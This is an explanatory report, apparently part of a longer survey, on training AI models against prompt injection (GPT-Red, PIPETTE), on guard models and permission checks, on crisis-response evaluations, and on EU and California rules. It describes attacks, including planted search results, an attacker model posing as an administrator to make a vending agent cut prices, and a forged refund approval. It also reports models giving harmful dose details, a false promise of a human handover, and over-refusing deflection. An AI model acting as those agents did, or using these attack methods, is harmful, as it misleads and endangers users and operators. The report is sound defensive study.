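Human red teams can't write enough attacks for large-scale training, so developers also train models to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for a browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger effort, in which OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model.

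Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question using web search. Software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defending model leak private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks reject the final version if it changes anything a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task.

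In this setup, called self-play, both models learn from these rewards, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on. In a smaller experiment, training against an attacker that was also learning made defenders more robust than training against a fixed one.

In early self-play trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weak points, which encouraged the attacker to probe each one. In their tests, attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight.

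### What the GPT-Red figures measure

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of the scenarios from a public red-teaming contest. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and the humans did in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

Some of that advantage came from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better once it could try drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

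GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and dealt with customers by chat. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this partly by posing as an administrator, much as De Ceukelaire used a forged approval to get a refund from a support assistant.

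OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that family, had a sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier. This figure applies only to OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from the user.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate depends on the test. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that it failed on 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate, about 75 times as high, matters more for an assistant that reads its customers' documents. TechRepublic points out that both rates are shares of attack attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use.

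OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts.

A model can also resist attacks by being less useful. OpenAI checked for this with its usual capability tests and with legitimate requests that an overcautious model might refuse. It found no loss on the capability tests and concluded that the model had not become robust by refusing legitimate requests.

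The next generation did even better against attacks from the same attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports failure rates of 0.01% for direct injections and 0.21% for indirect ones.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a model becomes more robust when it is trained on attacks from a generator that finds more successful ones. It used two published generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

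The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy was trained on. The worst-case rate, meaning the highest of the three attack success rates, was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the other.

The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method, fine-tuning on sample actions. The table also includes the team's generator, PIPETTE-Red.

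| Model | Generator | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
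| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but only one difference was larger than two tasks. That difference, 19 against 11, is not conclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if both copies were equally robust and their results independent. The Llama comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith's collection there was only 7% larger. On Qwen3-4B, where the sizes differed greatly, the larger collection gave a much weaker defence with one training method and a slightly stronger one with the other.

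The 40 tasks were not typical either. The researchers picked tasks that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The percentages would therefore probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

According to He and colleagues, this happened because many of the attacks were rewordings of a few. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by repeating the trick across tasks. Both generators had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their generator could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had noticed that earlier automated red teams also often repeated known strategies.

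The collection of known attacks used for training can itself be skewed, so that it misrepresents the attacks the assistant will face. Suppose one collection has 7,000 attacks, of which 6,700 use the same trick and 100 use each of three others. Another has 4,000 attacks, with 1,000 for each of the four tricks. The smaller collection has ten times as many examples of each of the three rarer tricks, so a model trained on it may well resist them better.

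PIPETTE-Red's results support this explanation, because its collection was the largest for both models and gave the strongest defence every time. A large collection does no harm if it also covers more strategies.

### Rewarding attacks for being new

PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to describe how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving aside details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. When the generator produces another attack, an LLM judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully the known strategies explain it, and software converts the rating to a score E between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

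S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that known strategies explain completely earns nothing extra. If the judge gives it a 2, E is 0.25 and the extra reward is 0.75. The software updates the list regularly, so a new strategy soon stops being profitable.

The researchers used the same score to measure how well each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the generators had seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stopped improving early in training. These measurements are the best evidence for poor coverage as the explanation, but nobody has compared the judge's ratings with people's, and He and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage may not be the only cause.

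Collecting better attacks is only half the job, because the model also has to remain useful. A common reward for the defender is

U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if it finishes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up on the task scores zero, just like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't reveal what went wrong. Fine-tuning can cause an even larger loss. Llama 3.1 8B originally completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks, but after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks it completed only 15.

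The full PIPETTE method adds two remedies. It trains the agent to check whether the text it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores each word of the agent's output by comparing the word's probability when the model is told to ignore the injection with its probability when the model is told to obey it. Words that are more probable under the instruction to ignore the injection earn a higher reward. Qwen3-4B completed 63 ordinary tasks after this training, compared with 60 before, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 40. These gains are too small to mean much, but neither model completed fewer tasks than before.

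Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both models on the main benchmark. Persistent attackers did better. In another test, automated attackers had about 250 attempts per task and revised each one in light of the last:

| Model | Hijacked before PIPETTE training | Hijacked after it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
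| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The figures are for the stronger of two attack methods. They show a large improvement, but with four failures in 40 tasks, the true failure rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Someone who knew how the defence worked and used a stronger model might break more tasks.

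### Training better replies to people in distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company defined the kinds of harm, measured them, checked its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and the product, and measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the replies of different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train the model and track its performance.

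OpenAI reported results from an estimate of the change in real conversations, an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and clinicians' ratings of over 1,800 replies. The first two compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Fewer bad replies in real conversations | Good replies in the automated test, before and after | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
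|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The automated test shows the largest improvement. For emotional reliance, it found that the share of bad replies fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%, whereas the clinicians found a reduction of only 42%. The different starting points may explain part of this gap. Another likely reason is that the automated test scored replies by the same guides that OpenAI had used in training. A model can learn to satisfy those guides without improving as much in a clinician's independent judgment.

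OpenAI acknowledges another weakness in the estimates for real conversations. Only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small changes in how software detects them can greatly change the result. If the detector misses people who express their distress indirectly, the estimate leaves out their conversations, where the model may also do worse. The 65% reduction for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time, so it can't all be attributed to training.

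Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of replies. If about half of the replies were rated good, chance agreement would be 50% and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement at best. A developer can still train a model to avoid replies that nearly every clinician would reject, such as confirming that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts. But on the roughly one quarter of replies where clinicians disagreed, training has to favour one professional opinion over another.

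### Gains that a later model can lose

OpenAI later began testing its models with simulated users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update of ChatGPT, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of safe replies in conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so unsafe replies became three times as common. Scores for mental health and emotional reliance also fell, but those changes were not statistically significant.

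The old and new models scored almost the same (93.7% and 93.4%) on an ordinary self-harm test, which scores only the last reply in a fixed conversation. A developer that relied on that test would have missed the decline. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness that seldom shows up in real conversations. The trial with real users may also have been too small to detect a change in how often such rare replies occur.

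A month later, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. But OpenAI's tests of successive models show that improvements from one round of training don't automatically carry over to the next model, so the company has to test every new model for old failures. The Stanford team's results with medical prompts also suggested that this retesting is necessary.

OpenAI still describes it as a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. The October update also concentrated on three areas. The case of the man with OCD who keeps asking whether he hit a cyclist doesn't fit neatly into any of them, so that training may help him little.

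### What carries over to new failures

A developer has to leave some known failures out of training to test whether the training carries over to them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each type of task and the whole field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every one of these tests and 89% on the best one. This is progress on attacks and settings missing from its training, but it is far below the 99.95% the model achieved on GPT-Red's direct injections. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that faulty labels kept every model below 100% on some tests.

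An outside test of GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. It was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. The two models' failure rates on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, 3.77% and 0.21%, would suggest a larger one. With 15 independent attempts,

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.9623^15 ≈ 44%

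GPT-6 Astra: 1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3%.

This comparison is rough because real attempts aren't independent and the scenarios differ. But it suggests Astra improved more against the kind of attacker used in its training than against others. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so the 8.5% may not be due to training alone.

Attackers who can observe a defence and adapt to it usually find more failures than a fixed test. PIPETTE went through the loop only once, so it couldn't train on weaknesses that appeared in the finished model. Further rounds could find some of these weaknesses if the attack generator keeps searching for new strategies.

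Training on known failures makes an assistant more robust, especially against new versions of attacks it was trained on. The benefit shrinks as attacks and settings become less familiar, and it may not extend to other kinds of mistakes. Most of the injection tests here measured whether an agent carried out an attacker's task or broke a rule, so they provide little evidence about whether a health assistant would still accept a fabricated drug guideline, as models did in the thalidomide experiment.

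## Which safeguards around the model work, and what do they cost?

Even a well-trained model sometimes fails, so operators add safeguards that can stop a bad decision from reaching a customer. Some are ordinary software with fixed rules. Others are people, who get tired, or other language models, which can make the same mistakes as the model they check.

### Permission checks in ordinary software

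A permission check decides whether the person asking for an action is entitled to it. It is most dependable when the model has no part in the decision. Suppose a customer tells an account-recovery assistant that she has forgotten her password and can't open her old inbox, and asks for a reset link at a new address. A well-designed system could handle her request like this:

1. The model turns her message into a short request that names the action, the account and the new address. It can't see the account's details.
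2. Software checks who is asking, using the login session and ignoring the conversation. She isn't logged in, so she has no rights over any account yet.
3. Software compares the new address with the addresses on file, finds no match and refuses to send a link there. This is the check that didn't run at Meta.
4. Software offers her a proof of identity that the owner set up earlier, such as a code sent to the phone number on file, and limits the number of guesses.
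5. If she passes, software permits one action on one account, and the permission expires after a few minutes.
6. Software notifies every old address and phone number, then waits a day before the new address takes effect, so that the real owner can object.

A thief may jailbreak the model in the first step and make it request a stranger's account, but the later steps don't depend on anything the model writes. The same design would stop the forged refund approval that De Ceukelaire used, because software would look for the approval in the company's records instead of the customer's email.

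A permission check doesn't stop a thief who has also stolen the owner's phone. It locks out an honest owner who has lost every proof of identity she set up, and the one-day wait costs a business a day's sales. It also can't prevent harm from the advice itself, such as when a health assistant recommends the wrong drug.

A related safeguard is to limit what the assistant can access. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, describes a customer-service model that receives a customer's email, her purchase history and the company's internal price list, and has to offer her a discount. Even without an attacker, the model may copy the whole list into its reply. If software looked up her discount and gave the model only that number, the model could not leak the list.

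Similarly, a spending limit of $50 per refund prevents a forged approval from costing the company $4,200 in one message. But 84 successful $50 requests would still add up to $4,200, so there must also be a limit on the day's total. The drawback of a low limit is that staff must handle every larger refund.

Russinovich and colleagues call strict rules about which data may go to whom the most reliable way to manage indirect prompt injection, but they don't measure this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the reference they cite when describing such controls, and they left it in and pointed it out to readers. The best evidence for permission checks still comes from what happened at companies without them.

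### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Operators can also try to separate their own instructions from text that an outsider may have written. Labelling outside text as data helps, but Russinovich and colleagues warn that training can't guarantee that a model will treat it as data.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design called CaMeL, which uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The second has no tools and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date, from outside text. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block the plan from, for example, sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

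On a public set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with these guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It completed fewer because its plan can't change freely in response to what the agent reads. Some legitimate tasks need the plan to change in this way, for example when a customer asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an attached letter.

The design protects actions much better than it protects answers. If a patient asks what a guideline recommends and the guideline is forged, the second model may correctly extract the false recommendation, and the software will have no basis for blocking it.

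### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks messages to or from an assistant. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The guard first checks the user's message and blocks it if it breaks any rule on a list. Otherwise the assistant writes a reply, and the guard checks the message and reply together before the user sees the reply.

Most guards learn a fixed list of harms during training and can miss whatever is not on it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard trained on categories such as violence, but not on copyright, labels the question safe. Their own guard, RSafe, takes the operator's rules as input and reasons about them before it gives a verdict. They report that it matched leading guards on ordinary tests and did better on unfamiliar harms and jailbreaks.

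A domestic violence charity could use that flexibility to add a rule that any advice on removing tracking software must warn that removing it could alert the abuser. But RSafe was trained and tested on harmful content, and a missing warning in an otherwise correct answer may be harder to detect.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic added guard models to screen the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The guards cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in their sample. If that increase is real, a service with a million conversations a week would turn away another 3,800.

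Those guards covered a narrow subject, dangerous weapons, on which the rules can be fairly precise. Guards do less well when no single message breaks a rule. Russinovich and colleagues describe jailbreaks that escalate a little with each request, and note that harmless conversations often develop the same way. A thief's polite request for a password reset also contains nothing for a guard model to flag.

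Adding a guard also helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Suppose the assistant obeys 4% of planted instructions and the guard misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.4% get through. But if the guard's misses include every instruction the assistant obeys, all 4% get through. Two language models trained on similar text are likely to fail on some of the same attacks, whereas a permission check fails for different reasons.

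### Can models recognise a crisis?

An emotional-support assistant has to recognise when someone may be in danger and then reply well. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) tested both abilities. It combined 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forums and artificial conversations, for a total of about 239,000 user messages. Psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness helped define six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behaviour.

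Four experts and three models labelled 206 of the messages. GPT-4o mini agreed most with the experts, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.645, compared with 0.553 among the experts themselves. When one expert called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. The measured share of crises that a detector catches therefore depends on whose labels it is tested against.

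GPT-4o mini then labelled a test set of 2,044 messages and found no crisis in 60.2% of them. Five models answered each message three times, without a system prompt or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that the experts had written for each kind of crisis.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
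|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The overall rates look low partly because most of the messages involved no crisis. Grok 4 Fast gave 171 harmful replies, 146 of them to messages about suicide or self-harm. Yet its average score was higher than that of two models with far fewer harmful replies, so an operator choosing by average score would prefer the more harmful model. The rates for rare categories are less certain. Grok's 14% harmful rate for risky behaviour comes from 8 of 57 replies to only 19 messages.

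The most serious failures followed indirect questions, in which somebody in danger may ask for information without mentioning suicide. When one user asked how much non-prescription medicine would be fatal, Llama 4 Scout listed amounts for several drugs and put an emergency number at the end. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often opened with a short caution and then gave the harmful details. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such answers are especially misleading because they look careful.

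When a model replied badly to a risky message, it could often still recognise the risk. GPT-4o mini labelled a question about injuring oneself without pain as self-harm when its only task was to classify the message, but it gave a list of medical explanations when it answered the same question as an assistant. This is a good argument for a separate detector that can change how the assistant replies, although the classifying model also had definitions and examples that the assistant lacked.

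GPT-4o mini's other weakness was deflection. It often apologized that it couldn't provide the help the person needed and suggested a professional. Such replies usually scored in the middle of the scale, as did about 27% of its replies to suicidal messages. Other models gave American helpline numbers although the researchers were outside the United States. For someone who has just gathered the courage to call, a number that doesn't work can be worse than none.

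GPT-4o mini scored every model's replies, including its own, but gave its own the lowest average, so bias towards its own replies probably doesn't explain the ranking. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts' scores were that close 95% of the time. The study covers only single messages in English, and the models lacked the system prompts and filters that finished products have.

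### Why most alerts are wrong

Like the knowledge-graph screen for medical answers, a crisis detector can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because real cases are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 weekly users would have 1,500 people at risk. A hypothetical detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other users would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

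| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |

The share of alerts that are right is

1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%,

or one in eight. The detector is wrong about only 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are 666 times as many of them. For half of the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 700.

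The 1% must also be a rate per user, not per message. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, a person who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). OpenAI makes the same comparison with tests for rare diseases and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Its 0.15% figure also comes from imperfect detection, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

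The right response depends on what it costs the seven people in eight who don't need it. If a correct alert brings a benefit B and a false one does harm C, responding to every alert is worthwhile when

1,425 × B > 9,985 × C,

so C has to be less than about one seventh of B. A gentle question about how the person is feeling, with the number of a local helpline, easily passes that test. Sending the police to someone's home probably doesn't, since an unexpected visit can frighten or endanger a person who was writing a crime novel.

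Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which OpenAI says apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Flagging someone by mistake has a fairly small downside, since that person gets a slower and perhaps more careful answer. But the switch may come after several bad replies, and in SIM-VAIL, correcting one reply improved the next few only modestly.

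An operator can add a second check before stronger responses. If it confirms 90% of the correct alerts and only 5% of the false ones, about 1,283 correct alerts and 499 false ones remain, so 72% are right. The second check misses another 142 people at risk, who should still get the question and the helpline number that the first alert triggers. This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to misclassify messages that the first detector got wrong, which is optimistic if both are language models.

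### Handing over to a person

A person can call a customer back, consult a colleague or take responsibility for an exception, but staff are expensive. If each alert takes a trained worker ten minutes, the 11,410 alerts from the first detector take about 1,900 hours a week, the work of 48 full-time staff. The 1,782 that pass the second check take about 300 hours, or seven to eight staff. A service with fewer staff will have a queue, and somebody at immediate risk can't wait long.

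Reviewers also make mistakes, partly because they trust the assistant too much. Russinovich and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a model's wrong answers and followed a robot's directions in an emergency just after watching it perform badly. Attention also fades over a long shift. An employee who has seen seven false alarms may read the eighth message less carefully, even though that alarm could be real.

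The handover has to actually happen, unlike the one ChatGPT promised Allan Brooks. Software should start it and tell the user that it has happened, instead of leaving the model to write a plausible sentence about it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues add that paywalls and usage limits should not cut off someone in a crisis. They also want assistants to ask later whether the suggested help was useful, which the models they tested often failed to do.

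### Monitoring after release

Some failures appear only when real people use an assistant. Monitoring can shorten these failures, but somebody has usually been harmed by the time it detects them. Monitoring works best when the operator knows exactly what must never happen. For example, password reset links should never go to an address that isn't on file, so a program that counted the ones that did could have exposed Meta's flaw early, with almost no false alarms.

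Harmful advice has no such clear sign, so the operator has to find it by reading samples of conversations or using another model. The operator also has to keep checking as the users and their messages change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's inputs can change for ordinary reasons, such as a new X-ray machine producing different images, and that a model's output can change its later inputs.

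A crisis detector could cause such a loop. If every mention of suicide triggers the same helpline message, some users may learn to avoid the word. The operator would then see fewer alerts and could wrongly conclude that fewer people are in danger.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. In the base-rate example, people reviewing every alert would read the conversations of 9,985 people a week who were not at risk, many of whom may have written something they had told nobody else. Longer records make detection easier but would do more damage if they leaked. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using earlier conversations, with the user's permission, to notice warning signs.

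Axios also reported that OpenAI planned to let users name trusted contacts. For most people, a message to a friend may be a good compromise between doing nothing and calling the police. But it could be dangerous for someone whose partner insisted on being the contact, so users need a way to change the contact without the partner knowing.

An operator can limit the intrusion by running the first check automatically, showing reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation, and deleting false alarms soon afterwards. But deleting them also removes the records the operator needs to find out whom its detector wrongly flags.

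### Refusals and unequal mistakes

Over-refusal means declining or deflecting a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. A nurse may need to know which dose of a medicine is toxic, and so may a parent whose child has swallowed some. Deflection is also a failure in a real crisis. GPT-4o mini's stock apology gave no dangerous information, but it gave very little help to the person who had asked for it.

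Operators don't have to choose between preventing deaths and avoiding unnecessary refusals, though defenders of strict filters argue that preventing a death justifies a few such refusals. In the JMIR study, GPT-5 nano had the fewest harmful replies and also the highest average score. Even its standard replies often named a helpline for the user's region and suggested simple ways to calm down. Much of the harm from a false alarm comes from blocking the conversation, and an assistant can avoid that harm by continuing to talk carefully.

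False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned from labels by raters who often misread the dialect. Today's guard models are much more complex, so the figure doesn't apply to them, but they also learn from people's labels and could pick up a similar bias.

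Suppose a crisis detector wrongly flags 2% of the speakers of one dialect and 1% of everyone else. If 100,000 of the service's users speak the dialect and 150 of them are at risk, the detector correctly flags about 142 and wrongly flags 1,997 others. Only one in 15 alerts for this group is correct. Its members are interrupted more often than other users and have more strangers reading their messages, and reviewers may learn to take their alerts less seriously.

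Raising the threshold for the group would reduce false alarms but could mean missing more people in danger. Improving the labels is safer. Sap and colleagues found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets data and robustness requirements only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that Annex III of the Act contains a complete list of stand-alone high-risk uses, and that whether a system falls under one of them depends on its intended purpose.

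| Assistant's purpose | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Recovering lost accounts or tracking orders | No, these uses are not on the list |
| Assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Grading students' work | Yes |
| Diagnosing patients, as part of a regulated medical device | It can be, under separate rules for products |
| General conversation, including with people in distress | Not for that purpose alone |

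A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. According to the draft, having a human approve the decisions is not enough to qualify. The draft also says a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into several harmless-looking parts, including linked AI agents. An agency's assistant that explains how to apply for housing aid would probably fall outside the rules, but not if it also scored the applications.

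The general chatbots in the JMIR study show the weakness of relying on a system's intended purpose. People in crisis use these chatbots for support whether or not the developer intended it. The Act has other rules for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots, but Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to the chatbots just because distressed people use them.

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible, and suited to the people and places for which the provider intends the system. Providers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's output influences its later input, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

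The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and security, requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. It is less clear whether the second requirement covers an assistant that learns from users' votes only when its developer trains a new version, but Article 10 would still apply to the votes as training data.

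Neither article sets a maximum failure rate. Providers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Technical standards were supposed to make such duties more precise, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

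The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 10 and 15 will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties were not postponed. Since August 2, 2026, assistants have generally had to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI.

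California regulates the companion chatbots that the European list leaves out. Its law SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, such as an account-recovery assistant. It will usually cover an emotional-support assistant, and it may cover a general chatbot, depending on how courts read the definition.

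Operators of companion chatbots must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

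From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. If the service in the base-rate example sent a referral after every alert, it would make 11,410 in a single week. Of these, 9,985 would go to people who were not at risk, and the total would not show the 75 at-risk people whom the detector missed.
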